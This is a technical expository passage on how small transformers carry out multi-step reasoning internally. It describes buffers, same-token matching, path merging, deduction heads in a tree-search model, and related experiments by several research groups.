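The product in brackets is called the kernel. If it is close to the identity matrix, the score for a position that stores the same token is close to the inner product of A with itself, which is about 1. The score for a position that stores a different token is close to 0, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Wang and colleagues call this same-token matching.

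The head then copies the vector it has found, and the last position becomes

$$a + bV_2 + aV_1V_2$$

B is now in a second buffer. The last term is a by-product, a copy of A that came along with B.

Layer 3 has to search for B, and the same calculation gives a different kernel:

$$bV_2\,M_3\,(bV_1)^{T} = b\,\bigl(V_2M_3V_1^{T}\bigr)\,b^{T}$$

If this kernel is also close to the identity, the last position attends to the C in the pair B C, which stores B in its first buffer. The last position then receives *cV*<sub>3</sub>, and the output stage reads C from the third buffer.

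| After | Position of B in "A B" | Position of C in "B C" | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | B | C | A |
| Layer 1 | B, with A in buffer 1 | C, with B in buffer 1 | A |
| Layer 2 | Still available to later positions | Still available to later positions | A, with B in buffer 2 |
| Layer 3 | No longer needed | No longer needed | A, with B in buffer 2 and C in buffer 3 |

The separate formats matter most in layer 3. If the last position stored A and B in the same format, its query would match both tokens equally well. Half of its attention would go back to the pair A B, and the output would be a mixture of B and C.

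To check the trained weights, Wang and colleagues built a matrix of how strongly each token matches itself and every other token, with the self-matches on the diagonal. To calculate the matching score, they applied a softmax to each row and averaged the diagonal, so a score of 1 means that every token matches only itself. When they repeated the calculation with the MLPs included, the diagonal entries remained the largest in most cases, even for tokens that never occurred in training.

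The trained kernels cannot be close to the identity. Queries and keys have 64 dimensions, so the 400-by-400 kernel has rank at most 64, while the identity has rank 400. At best, the kernel's diagonal entries can be clearly larger than its other entries. That is enough to distinguish most tokens, because the correct match only has to score clearly higher than the others in the softmax.

The matching condition doesn't refer to any particular token. A kernel near the identity matches any vector with itself, including the embedding of a token the model has never processed. This explains how the model can handle unfamiliar tokens at all, and the imperfect kernels may explain some of its errors on them.

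### Seven steps with random weights

The same reasoning gives a recipe for building a model without training it. Wang and colleagues fill every *V<sub>ℓ</sub>* with random numbers and choose the other weights to fit. In layer 1, the queries and keys match each token with its partner by position. From layer 2 on, the key matrix is the transpose of *V*<sub>1</sub>, which reads the first buffer. The query matrix is the identity in layer 2 and the transpose of *V*<sub>*ℓ*−1</sub> in every later layer, which reads the most recent result. The kernel of a later layer is then

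$$V_{\ell-1}V_{\ell-1}^{T}\,V_1V_1^{T} \approx I$$

because each random matrix nearly cancels with its own transpose. The MLPs have zero weights and do nothing.

An eight-layer model built in this way took seven steps, one in each layer after the first. It gave the correct answer when the pairs were in natural, reverse or random order, and also when the researchers inserted irrelevant tokens. To keep the noise low, they used 10,000 dimensions for the residual stream and for the queries, keys and values. The noise shrinks with the square root of the width, so at 400 dimensions it would be five times as large. The construction proves that the architecture can carry out the procedure, but not that training finds the same weights.

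Seven steps take seven lookup layers here because each result needs a new buffer and a layer that can read it. With chain of thought, two layers are enough for a written chain of any length. After the first lookup, the model writes B, which enters the network again at the bottom with its ordinary embedding. B now has the same format that A had, so the kernel of layer 2 can match it and the output stage can again read the result from the second buffer. Training has to get one kernel right instead of one for each step. The number of stored results doesn't grow, because every written token starts with a fresh vector.

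### More steps than lookup layers

Wang and colleagues also trained a four-layer model that could solve four-step puzzles, although only three of its layers were available for lookups. It did so by taking two steps in parallel within one layer. While the last position took its first step, another position joined two pairs from further along the chain, and the last position later collected both steps at once. Joining partial paths like this is called path merging. The positions of the pairs serve as extra working memory. In Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model, register tokens, which are positions with no information of their own, serve the same purpose.

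This model also relied less on the tokens themselves. Only one layer matched tokens, while the later layers matched stored positions. They could do this because a vector that has received a copy also carries information about where the copy came from.

Wang and colleagues conjectured that the number of possible steps grows exponentially with depth. They treat each position as a container with a set of tokens and a set of positions. An earlier container passes its contents to a later one if they share a token or a position, or if the two positions form a pair. When the researchers simulated these rules on 1,000 random sequences, the number of tokens in the last container grew roughly exponentially with each round. The conjecture assumes that the residual stream is wide enough to keep all the buffers apart and that information moves only by same-token matching in the attention layers, without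 using the MLPs. Wang and colleagues note that large language models are far too narrow to meet the first assumption.

Members of the same group later replaced the conjecture with a theorem. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, proved that under similar rules the maximum number of forward steps *S* in a model with *L* layers satisfies

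$$2^{L-1}-1 \;\le\; S \;\le\; \frac{3^{L-1}-1}{2}$$

provided that the chain is long enough. The lower bound holds for every order of the pairs. Each layer after the first can join two neighbouring stretches of the chain, which doubles the length covered. The upper bound applies to the most favourable orders, in which a position in the middle can absorb the stretch before it and the stretch after it in the same layer. The length then triples, but half of what the last position gathers lies behind the start token and is no use for the answer.

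| Layers | One step per lookup layer | Steps possible in any order | Steps possible in the best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| 8 | 7 | 127 | 1,093 |

Read the other way, the lower bound means that the depth needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

A three-layer model is small enough to test the theory on. Tian and colleagues trained one on chains of three, four and five steps, again with test pairs that never occurred in training. The model was perfect on three steps, as the lower bound allows. Accuracy was 46.1 per cent on four steps, which should be possible only in some orders, and 25.1 per cent on five, which should be impossible.

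The rules imply that the model can take four steps only if the pairs come in a certain order. In the chain A→B→C→D→E, the last position retrieves the step from A to B in layer 2. In the same layer, the position of the third pair, C D, can collect B C and D E, but only if both come before it in the sequence, because of the causal mask. It then holds the stretch from B to E, and the last position can retrieve E in layer 3. If C D comes before B C or D E, no position connects B with E before layer 3.

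As predicted, the trained model solved about 90 per cent of the four-step puzzles with the favourable order and about 20 per cent of the others. In a random order, the third pair, C D, comes after both neighbours one time in three, which implies an overall accuracy of about 43 per cent, close to the measured 46.1. This is good evidence that path merging limits the model, because the theory predicts which puzzles it will fail on as well as how many. A general statistical shortcut would not explain why the model does so much better when C D comes after both neighbours.

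The theorem concerns how much information can reach the last position, but the model must also distinguish the answer from everything else stored there. Tian and colleagues constructed a transformer that does this at the maximum depth, so the limit can be reached in principle. Trained models have less room to store this information. Tian and colleagues found that three-layer transformers need large hidden dimensions to reason in parallel, as expected from the buffer account.

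### Supplying the buffers in advance

If learning to reason vertically means learning to build separate buffers, a model that starts with some of them should learn faster. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding fixed random matrices *Z<sub>ℓ</sub>* to the weights:

$$V_\ell \;\to\; V_\ell + \beta_\ell Z_\ell, \qquad M_\ell \;\to\; M_\ell + \alpha_\ell Z_{\ell-1}$$

The random matrices stay fixed during training, and the model learns only how strongly to use them, through the scalars *α<sub>ℓ</sub>* and *β<sub>ℓ</sub>*. Each layer now uses *Z<sub>ℓ</sub>* to write a second copy of what it retrieves, and the next layer's query-key matrix contains the same matrix to help that layer find the copy.

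They compared this with an older method that adds multiples of the identity matrix instead and is known to help with one-step problems. The buffer account predicts that the older method will fail on longer chains. When a position that holds *b* receives a copy of *a*, the two methods produce

$$\text{identity: } aV + (\beta a + b), \qquad \text{random: } aV + \beta aZ + b$$

The identity method puts A and B into the same format, where they interfere with each other. The random method gives A a new buffer.

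The test used a three-layer model with only 30,000 two-step training sequences, too few for the ordinary model to generalize even to new puzzles with familiar tokens. The identity method made no difference. The random method, which adds six trainable numbers to this model, greatly improved accuracy when *α* and *β* started with the same sign or *α* started at zero. The dependence on sign helps rule out the possibility that any random disturbance of the weights would have worked. A further control could give the query-key matrices random matrices unrelated to those in the value path. Under the buffer account, this should help little, because the next layer would have no ready-made way to read the new buffer.

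The method also worked on problems in English. Wang and colleagues generated 500,000 three-step examples of PrOntoQA, a benchmark of short logic problems, for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 12 heads per layer. With the random matrices, the model needed 75 per cent fewer training iterations to generalize. It was also as stable as the ordinary model when the researchers inserted random tokens into the test problems, while the models with identity matrices were the least stable. These results come from the preprint. The published version of 2025 reports that the method adds 132 trainable parameters and brings significant improvements on seven datasets, including PrOntoQA, LogicAsker and LogicInference.

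Faster training is indirect evidence for the mechanism. It supports the idea that separate storage is useful but hard to learn. However, a large model could benefit from the extra matrices without using them for the lookups traced above.

### Tokens that training never used

Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) found in *To See the Unseen* that standard transformers often can't reason as well with symbols they have never encountered as with familiar ones, although a model that matches any token with itself should be able to. They trained ten-layer models with 60 to 75 million parameters on logic puzzles made of Horn clauses (rules with one conclusion and any number of premises). The models wrote out a forward chain before answering. All of them did well with familiar symbols, but the standard ones failed when even one symbol was new. They tended to leave the new symbol out of the chain or replace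 it with a familiar one, and most of their errors were answering "no" when the correct answer was "yes".

This doesn't contradict the 82 per cent reported by Wang and colleagues, because the tasks differ in what the model has to write. A model that takes two steps internally can pass through an unfamiliar token in the middle of the chain without writing it. A model that reasons horizontally has to write every symbol it derives, and training has taught it never to produce one that was absent from the data. If the same applies to the three-layer model, its errors should be concentrated in puzzles where the unfamiliar token is the answer.

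Lazić and colleagues also identified a second obstacle, which arises when several symbols are new. During training, the output vectors of unused tokens become nearly identical. For two tokens *i* and *j* that never occur as targets, they proved that a step of gradient descent changes the distance between the output vectors *w<sub>i</sub>* and *w<sub>j</sub>* according to

$$\lVert w_j^{t+1}-w_i^{t+1}\rVert \;\le\; \bigl(1-\lambda\eta_t+\eta_t r^2p_t\bigr)\,\lVert w_j^{t}-w_i^{t}\rVert$$

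Here *η<sub>t</sub>* is the learning rate, *λ* the strength of weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero), *r* a bound on the length of the final hidden vector, and *p<sub>t</sub>* the highest probability the model gives either token on any training example. Once the model fits its data, *p<sub>t</sub>* is close to zero, so the factor in brackets falls below 1 and the two vectors get closer with every step. The proof covers plain gradient descent, but the same collapse appeared in experiments with AdamW, the optimizer used to train most transformers.

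These models use one matrix for both embedding and output, as many language models do, so the collapse also makes the new symbols look alike in the input. Same-token matching can then fail even with a perfect kernel, because each new symbol also matches the others. Wang and colleagues' design has a separate output matrix, so the input embeddings of unused tokens can keep their random directions and stay easy to tell apart.

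The two obstacles need different remedies. To help the model write new symbols, Lazić and colleagues added attention heads that pass input embeddings directly to the output stage. With these copying heads, a model trained on 9,600 symbols could handle one new symbol. Models trained on 600 or 2,400 symbols learned to do this early in training but later lost the ability. When every symbol was new, copying heads alone failed at all vocabulary sizes. Models with copying heads succeeded when the researchers also prevented the collapse, either by freezing the embeddings at their random starting values or by resetting them at intervals throughout training. Resetting them only during the first 10,000 of 50,000 steps also worked for all but the smallest vocabulary, even though the output vectors then collapsed again, to a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means two vectors point in the same direction).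 Attention in those models was apparently still sharp enough to tell the symbols apart. However, freezing the embeddings made small models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text.

The collapse also occurs in Google's Gemma 3 models, which reserve 99 unused tokens for developers. In the instruction-tuned one-billion-parameter version, the average cosine similarity between these tokens was 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the figures were 0.24 and 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on logic puzzles, it reached about 90 per cent accuracy in under 500 steps when the symbols were letters or English adjectives. It took about 5,000 steps when the symbols were the unused tokens.

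## A six-layer model that climbs a tree from leaf to root

The three-layer model of Wang and colleagues never has to choose a branch, because each token in its puzzles leads to only one other. In the tree puzzles of Brinkmann and colleagues, paths fork, and the model often has to pick the right branch before it writes its first token. Their six-layer transformer finds the branch by working backward from the goal, climbing one edge in each layer after the first. This account fits the model closely when the goal is at most five edges away. On longer paths, the model also prepares pieces of the path in advance, but how it joins them is less clear.

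### The puzzle

Each tree has 16 numbered nodes, and no node has more than two children. The prompt lists the 15 edges in shuffled order, followed by the goal, which is always a leaf, and the root. The model has to write the path from the root to the goal. Maltoni and Ferrara use this tree as an example:

```
4 ─┬─ 8 ─┬─ 2 ── 5 ── 9
   │     └─ 11 ─┬─ 7
   │            └─ 15 ── 6 ─┬─ 14
   │                        └─ 1
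   └─ 13 ── 10 ── 12 ─┬─ 3
                      └─ 0
```

Its prompt and the correct output are:

```
11→7, 8→2, 12→3, 11→15, 6→14, 4→8, 10→12, 15→6,
2→5, 4→13, 12→0, 6→1, 8→11, 5→9, 13→10 | 9 : 4        8 2 5 9
```

The first output token has to be 8 or 13. Both nodes have descendants several levels down, so nothing near the root shows which is correct. The model can only tell by following the chain of parents up from the goal, 9, through 5 and 2 to 8, so it has to find almost the whole path before it can write the first token. If a root has only one child, the model can write the first token without searching. After a fork, each correct token brings the current node one edge closer to the goal, which makes the remaining choices easier.

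The model has one attention head per layer, a residual stream of 128 dimensions, and MLPs with 512 hidden units, for a total of 1.2 million parameters. Brinkmann and colleagues trained it on 150,000 trees in less than a day on a single graphics processor. They report that it wrote 99.7 per cent of the paths correctly on 15,000 new trees.

The model could not have memorized the trees. Brinkmann and colleagues count the possible trees with the formula

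$$16!\cdot C(15) = 16!\cdot\frac{30!}{16!\,15!} \approx 2\times 10^{20}$$

where *C*(15) is a Catalan number. The formula counts too many, because it allows more than two children per node and treats the order of siblings as a difference. Without these extra cases, about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> different trees remain, or roughly two trillion for every tree in the training set.

### Five layers for four edges

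On the example tree, the model needs five layers to trace the path from 9 back to 4. Layer 1 copies the first node of every edge to the position of the second, so the position of 5 in 2→5 also holds 2. It also copies the goal, 9, to the last position of the prompt, which already holds the root, 4. From layer 2 on, the last position looks up the parent of the node it reached most recently.

| Layer | Edge that the last position finds | Node it gains |
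|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 9, copied from the goal |
| 2 | 5→9 | 5 |
| 3 | 2→5 | 2 |
| 4 | 8→2 | 8 |
| 5 | 4→8 | 4, the current node |
| 6 | No further climb | None |

The model can't climb in layer 1, because the last position doesn't yet hold the goal and the edges are not yet joined. Each later layer can climb one edge, so a model with *L* layers can climb *L* − 1 edges, and this six-layer model can climb five. Maltoni and Ferrara illustrate the same path with a five-layer model, which is just deep enough. Their caption mistakenly gives the edge into 9 as 4→9.

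In this example, the climb reaches 4 with one layer left. Brinkmann and colleagues observed that when the root is four steps from the goal, the head in layer 6 stops climbing. *Interpreting Planning in Transformers* (Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues, 2023), a research hackathon report that two of them had worked on earlier, offers a possible explanation. In a similar six-layer tree model, positions close to the goal began attending to themselves once they had no more edges to climb. The report suggests that the MLPs detect when the search is complete, but does not test this idea.

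After the model writes 8, that token occupies the last position and the climb starts again from 9. This time it takes three steps.

### Deduction heads

The deduction heads that climb the tree work like induction heads in reverse. An induction head finds an earlier A and returns the B that followed it. A deduction head finds the edge that ends in B and returns the A at its start:

$$[A][B]\ldots[B] \rightarrow [A]$$

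Both kinds of head depend on an earlier layer that copies a token into a neighbouring position, so that the position holds both that token and its own. An induction head finds a position by its copied token and returns the position's own token, while a deduction head does the reverse.

In Brinkmann and colleagues' formula for the match in layer 2, the deduction head's key comes directly from the embedding of the edge's second node, while the query comes from the goal that layer 1 copied. The value also depends on layer 1, because it has to contain the parent. The earlier head therefore seems to feed the query and the value but not the key, although an appendix to the paper attributes deduction heads to K-composition. In K-composition, a head's keys are computed from an earlier head's output.

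The matching also differs from that in Wang and colleagues' model, which matches identical tokens. Here each node has one token for the start of an edge and another for the end. When the last position receives the start token for 5 from 5→9, it has to match it with the end token for 5 in 2→5. The model must learn 16 such pairs, one for each node.

### Testing the climb

Linear probes provide evidence that layer 1 does both jobs. The F1 score for reading a whole edge from the position of its second node rose from 0.11 to 1.00 in that layer. The score for reading the goal from positions in the output path, including the root, rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

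Interventions in the earlier hackathon model suggest that it also uses the copied goal. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the model on two prompts with the same tree but different goals, and patched one position at a time. Patching the goal's position before the first layer considerably changed the choice at the fork. Patching it after the first layer had little effect, as expected if the model had already copied the goal elsewhere.

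Brinkmann and colleagues tested the climb with causal scrubbing. They hypothesized that the head in layer *ℓ* writes the node *ℓ* − 1 edges above the goal into the last position. In the example, the head in layer 4 should write 8, which is three edges above 9. Its output should be interchangeable with the same head's output on any other tree that has 8 three edges above its goal, even if the goal and the rest of the tree are different. They made such swaps for each head and measured how much of the model's performance remained.

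For paths of up to five edges, recovery was close to 100 per cent. This is strong evidence about direction as well as content. Path lengths vary, so a node three edges above the goal may be one edge below the root in one tree and four in another. If the heads counted steps from the root rather than from the goal, swaps between such trees would lower recovery.

On longer paths, the swaps in the first four layers still did little harm, but those in the last two made the model confidently choose wrong nodes. A confident error can score worse than a uniform guess, which makes the recovery score negative, and the published plot's axis extends to −200 per cent. The heads in layers 5 and 6 therefore act as deduction heads on short paths but do something else on long ones.

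### Register tokens and longer paths

One of Brinkmann and colleagues' prompts has a path of ten edges:

12 → 10 → 0 → 8 → 1 → 5 → 11 → 7 → 4 → 13 → 15

The root, 12, has two children, 10 and 14. Five climbs from the goal, 15, reach 13, 4, 7, 11 and 5 in turn. Node 5 is four edges below 10, so the simple climb doesn't determine whether the model should write 10 or 14.

The model supplements this climb with parallel climbs at other positions, called register tokens. Some of these tokens, such as commas, carry no information about the tree. Others are the first nodes of edges, whose positions can be reused because layer 1 has already copied those nodes to the second nodes' positions. In the ten-edge example, the highlighted registers are the vertical bar before the goal and the 10 in the edge 10→0.

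Layer 1 copies a node of the tree, called a subgoal, into each register, and the following layers climb from there. After layer 4, a register can hold a path of three edges. If the last position holds the path from B to the goal and a register holds the path from A to B, the model can join them at B and move up several edges at once. This is path merging, as in Wang and colleagues' four-layer model.

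Most registers come before the goal in the prompt, so the causal mask prevents the goal from influencing their subgoals. Brinkmann and colleagues examined these subgoals in 1,000 trees, counting a node as a register's subgoal if it received at least 0.3 of the register's attention. Each register usually had the same node number as its subgoal, such as node 6 for the register at position 36. This pattern comes from the weights of layer 1, which match the embedding of a register's position with the tokens of particular nodes. The subgoal was a different node when the usual one was a leaf or had not yet appeared as the start of an edge.

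These fixed preferences still produce varied starting points, because the same number can label any part of a tree. But they also lead the registers to prepare many stretches that turn out to be useless. The model does this extra work in parallel, so it needs no additional layers.

The causal mask also limits how far a search at a register can climb. The 10 in 10→0 comes before the end of that edge and before the last edge in the list, 12→10, so a search at this register can reach node 0 but can't continue to 10 or 12. The vertical bar comes after all 15 edges, so the mask doesn't limit a search there.

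To check that the registers hold partial paths, Brinkmann and colleagues trained a probe to predict the edges of each path from the registers' vectors after layer 4. They read the expected paths from the attention pattern, which was possible because each head attended almost entirely to one position at a time. The probe was trained on 8,000 examples and reached an F1 score of 92.82 out of 100 on another 8,000. Because the labels came from the model's own attention, the result confirms that the registers keep what the heads retrieve, but it does not show that the last position uses that information.

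Brinkmann and colleagues provided that evidence with activation patching. They replaced the register vectors after layer 4 with vectors from another tree and measured the effect on the output logits. They restricted the test to trees with long paths and to nodes with more than one child, where the model had to choose a branch. They did ten runs of 1,000 samples each. The replacement had no effect for path lengths up to four, a minimal effect at five, and a significant effect beyond that.

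This pattern strongly suggests that the registers help mainly on paths too long for the simple climb. If the foreign vectors had merely disrupted the network, performance on short paths should have suffered too. However, the test replaced everything stored at the registers, so it can't show that the partial paths were the cause. A more specific test would insert a register from a tree in which B has a different parent. If the model merges paths at B, its output should move towards the branch that contains the false parent.

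### A one-step lookahead

Replacing the registers did not account for all of the model's behaviour on long paths. Brinkmann and colleagues traced part of the rest to a heuristic they call one-step lookahead, in which the model identifies the children of the current node and favours those that are not leaves.

They trained two probes at the last position, one for the current node's children and one for whether those children are leaves:

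| F1 score, out of 100 | After layer 4 | After layer 5 | After layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children of the current node | 0.00 | 47.88 | 98.20 |
| Which children are leaves | 0.00 | 49.71 | 95.76 |

Judging by the scores in Brinkmann and colleagues' published version, this information first appears in layer 5 and is nearly complete after layer 6. Their text places both stages one layer earlier, but they also say the heads in layers 5 and 6 are responsible, which agrees with the scores.

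These two heads find the current node's children indirectly, by attending to every edge except those that start at that node. Each edge they attend to raises the logit of its first node and lowers that of its second. Nodes already on the path also get lower logits.

At the root of the example tree, the heads skip the edges 4→8 and 4→13, so 8 and 13 avoid the penalty for being the second node of an edge. Both also gain from the edges to their own children. A leaf such as 7 only loses, because it is only ever the second node of an edge. A node in the middle of a chain, such as 5, gains once and loses once, which roughly cancel out.

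The cancellation can't be exact for every node if all contributions are the same size. Node 11 has two children and one parent, so it would gain twice, lose once and tie with 13. The contributions must therefore vary in size, or another part of the network must suppress such nodes. Equal contributions would also favour 8 over 13 because 8 has more children, which has nothing to do with where the goal is.

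The heuristic is most useful when one of the two children is a leaf other than the goal. This is common on long paths. A path of 13 edges takes up 14 of the 16 nodes, leaving two for side branches. If both attach directly to the path, every wrong turn is a leaf, and the heuristic picks the right child at every fork. It can fail only if one of the two nodes is the child of the other. A path of 15 edges uses all 16 nodes, so it has no forks.

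High accuracy on the longest paths is therefore weak evidence of deep search. The difficult cases are paths too long for the simple climb but short enough to leave nodes for substantial side branches. The ten-edge example is one of them, because the wrong branch at its root contains five nodes.

### What happens in the last two layers

The single heads in layers 5 and 6 climb on short paths, contribute to the lookahead, and apparently merge partial paths when the goal is far away. Brinkmann and colleagues used another round of causal scrubbing to test these mechanisms together. They swapped the heads' outputs as before, but left the contributions from registers and from the second nodes of edges untouched in the last two layers. This recovered most of the performance at all path lengths.

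The result shows that the important information in those layers comes through the positions the test left intact. It is weaker evidence of what that information is or how the model combines it, because the test preserved the information whatever it meant. In an earlier version of their paper, Brinkmann and colleagues concluded that the mechanisms together explained most of the model's behaviour. The final version reports the same recovery but omits that conclusion.

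Merging could in principle cover the ten-edge example. After layer 4, the last position has climbed three edges, from 15 to 7. If one register holds the three edges above 7 and another the three above 1, layers 5 and 6 could add one stretch each and reach 10. But this requires registers with suitable subgoals, and the model selects most subgoals before it reads the goal. A head might also collect several stretches at once, or registers might exchange stretches with each other. Brinkmann and colleagues do not establish which of these happens, and Maltoni and Ferrara describe the merging mechanism as unexplained.

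Maltoni and Ferrara point out that six layers would be enough for every path in these trees if each layer doubled the distance covered, as in the lower bound of Tian and colleagues. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov and colleagues, 2024) reports a related strategy in models that expand the set of nodes reachable from every node. The tree model's registers climb only one edge per layer up to layer 4, so it doesn't appear to use repeated doubling. Its reliance on a heuristic therefore results from what it learned, not from being limited to six layers.

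### The order of the edges

Brinkmann and colleagues trained the model on shuffled edge lists but mainly analyzed prompts in backward order, which list the edges near the leaves first and those near the root last. At least one of their illustrated examples, the ten-edge tree above, has a mixed order. They report from preliminary observations that other orders lead to similar mechanisms with small differences, such as different registers.

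Results from the earlier model suggest that the order can matter more than this. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the positions of edges' second nodes also climbed the tree. In one prompt with the edges 8→7, 7→14 and 14→10, the position of 10 attended first to 14 and then to 7, so it could collect its more distant ancestors while the last position ran its own search. These searches could shorten the path the last position had to climb.

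They disappeared when the edges were in backward order. There, 14→10 comes before 7→14, so the causal mask prevents the position of 10 from looking up the parent of 14. The model still found the path reliably, presumably by other means. Backward order therefore makes the model easier to analyze by disabling a mechanism that may be active in ordinary shuffled prompts. If the final model has the same mechanism, the published analysis would underestimate how much of the search takes place at the edges.

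Sheshadri and colleagues also could not explain the last two layers of their model. They found similar backward searches in a second model with four heads per layer, trained to find shortest paths in graphs where every node can reach every other. In that model, some edges attended to the edges after them as well as those before. Backward chaining is thus not limited to trees, but a model trained on a different kind of graph can combine it with a forward search.

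### Repeating the experiment

Maltoni and Ferrara repeated the experiment with the original code and dataset and a model of the same size, but made three corrections. They scored the model on whole paths instead of individual tokens, removed a bias in how the program numbered the nodes, and gave each node a single token regardless of its place in an edge. Their model reached 99.9 per cent accuracy on both the training and validation data after about 50 epochs.

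The first correction conflicts with the original paper. Brinkmann and colleagues state that they counted an output as correct only if the complete path matched, but Maltoni and Ferrara found that the released code calculates accuracy per token. The original figure may have come from a different script, or the paper's description of the metric may be wrong.

The difference could affect how good a score of 99.7 per cent is. If this were the accuracy per token and errors were independent, the model would get about 98.5 per cent of five-token paths and 95.6 per cent of 15-token paths entirely right. These estimates are rough because errors are probably concentrated at forks. The dispute matters less after the replication, which shows that a model of this size can learn the task under the stricter score.

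A possible objection to the original design is that its separate tokens revealed each node's role. The replication uses a single token for each node and shows that the model can infer the role from the node's position in the edge. Deduction heads would then match two copies of the same token, as in Wang and colleagues' model.

Maltoni and Ferrara report that their experiments confirmed the original findings despite the numbering bias. For this model, however, they give accuracy figures and a description of the climb, but no new scrubbing or patching results. The replication therefore adds more support for the claim that six layers can learn to find these paths than for the claims about register tokens and path merging.

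## The tree task reversed, and training on the answer alone

The tree puzzle of Brinkmann and colleagues is hard because the output runs from the root down, while the easy search runs from the goal up. Maltoni and Ferrara tested what happens when the two directions agree. They used the network that had solved their implication puzzles, with two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs, and trained it on trees. It reached only 54 per cent accuracy on validation trees after 50 epochs when it had to write paths from root to leaf, but 99.7 per cent after two epochs when it had to write them from leaf to root.

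### One lookup per token or several

In the example tree from the previous section, the root is 4 and the goal is 9. The two versions of the task ask for the same path in opposite orders:

```
Root to leaf:   8 2 5 9
Leaf to root:   5 2 8 4
```

When the path runs from leaf to root, each token takes one lookup to find a node's parent, the same step that a deduction head performs in the six-layer model. Two layers are enough, one to join the ends of each edge and one to do the lookup. Maltoni and Ferrara found attention circuits in this model similar to those that complete rules in the implication model.

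When the path is written from root to leaf, one lookup per token is too few. Choosing between 8 and 13 takes three climbs from the goal, and the next choice, between 2 and 11, takes two. A model that follows edges and guesses at forks would get this path right one time in four, paths with one fork half the time, and unbranched paths every time, so it could score 54 per cent with hardly any search. Longer training would probably not have closed the gap, because Tian and colleagues proved that a two-layer model can take at most one silent step.

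The two-layer model on the reversed task and the six-layer model on the original task both chain backward. The two-layer model does this horizontally because it can output each node as soon as it finds it, but the six-layer model has to do it vertically because the first node it finds is one of the last it has to output.

### Whether the written path is a chain of thought

Maltoni and Ferrara describe root-to-leaf training as chain-of-thought supervision because the training targets list every node between the root and the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues describe the same training as free of chain of thought because their model has to carry out several steps of computation before each token and cannot spread them over earlier tokens.

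Both descriptions are accurate, but only a chain of thought in the second sense can make the first token easier. In the example, the model needs 5 and 2 to work out that the path starts with 8, but it writes both after 8. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) makes the same point about a related task. The reversed path is the chain of thought that would help, but the training data don't supply it before the first node.

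### The written path as a curriculum

The six-layer model's ability to learn the task at all needs explaining. Finding the first node of a long path is about as hard as deciding whether the goal can be reached from the root, and Maltoni and Ferrara could not get a model to learn that decision from yes-or-no answers. They suggest that the written path works as a curriculum, meaning training that moves from easy problems to hard ones. The last nodes of a path are close to the goal and need little search, so a model can learn to predict them first and then extend the same procedure to earlier nodes. Short paths could prepare the model for long ones in the same way.

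To test this idea, Maltoni and Ferrara measured validation accuracy after epochs 1, 2 and 10. They scored the model's predictions of individual nodes, giving it the correct path up to each one, and grouped the results by distance from the goal. After epoch 1, accuracy was much higher near the goal than far from it, and the gap shrank with training. They also scored whole paths that the model wrote on its own, grouped by length. After epoch 1, the model solved only some of the paths with one or very few edges, but by epoch 10 it reliably solved much longer ones. At epoch 2, paths of intermediate length were the hardest, which they attribute to very long paths having fewer forks.

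These measurements show the order in which the model learned, but not whether the early successes made the later ones possible. Easy predictions would come first even if they contributed nothing to the hard ones. The comparison with yes-or-no training doesn't settle this either, because the task changes from picking a node to judging whether a path exists, and the number of labels per tree drops from as many as 15 to one. A mixture of path lengths can't explain the difference by itself, because the yes-or-no version used trees from the same generator. A direct test would train the six-layer model on the same paths but leave the last few nodes out of the loss. If training on those nodes helps the model learn to climb, then without them it should learn the first node later or not at all.

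Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments come close to such a test. They used star graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave a central node and never fork again:

```
      ┌─ 7 ── 3 ── 12
  5 ──┼─ 9 ── 1 ── 8
      └─ 4 ── 6 ── 2
```

The prompt lists the edges in random order, then gives the centre (5) and a goal at the end of one branch (such as 8). The model has to write the path from the centre to the goal. Only the first step, from 5 to 9, requires a search. After that, each node has a single edge leading outward, so the model can follow the branch without locating the goal.

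A written path of this kind has no steps of intermediate difficulty, and writing it out didn't help. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained small transformers, the pretrained GPT-2 large, and Mamba (a different architecture) on 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs their accuracy was about 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of branches, which is the same as picking a branch at random. When the researchers supplied a wrong first node, most models followed that branch to its end almost every time. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports the same chance-level result on graphs of various sizes and finds that the first node is hard to learn even on its own.

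Reversing the path solved the problem, as it did for the trees, and even small models trained from scratch learned the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried keeping the original order but replacing the path in the model's input with uninformative tokens. The model still had to predict every node, but it could no longer predict the later ones by following the branch outward. Most models then failed to fit even the training data. On some of the easier graphs, however, models learned the whole task, including the first node. In GPT-2 large, accuracy rose first for the nodes closest to the goal.

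That result is better evidence for the curriculum explanation than the measurements on trees, because the researchers changed the training and the model could then learn a token it previously could not. It suggests that a written path helps when its later nodes train the model on short searches back from the goal. Forks in a tree can do this, since choosing the right branch at a fork near the goal takes only a short climb. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, found a more limited benefit from a deliberate curriculum. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch to take two, three or four silent steps. The training data needed grew exponentially with the number of steps, and a curriculum reduced this requirement but did not eliminate it.

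### Memorizing, counting and reading node numbers

In answer-only training on the implication task, the model learns to output a single 1 or 0 instead of the written chain. Maltoni and Ferrara used a network with six layers, eight heads per layer and MLPs, and enlarged the dataset from about 4,000 examples to 150,000. The model reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on the training examples but stayed close to chance on new ones, so it had memorized its data. Six layers are enough for a five-step chain at one step per layer, so the failure was not due to a lack of depth.

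The chains also varied in length, from one to five steps, so the model could in principle have started with the short ones. A mixture of lengths is therefore not always enough. More data might have helped, given the exponential growth in required data that Yao and colleagues measured.

The one apparent success came on the earlier version of the dataset, whose positive examples had one letter fewer than negative ones. A model with two layers, two heads and MLPs learned from 36,864 examples to give the right answer, but only by counting letters. Maltoni and Ferrara looked for induction heads in the model and found none.

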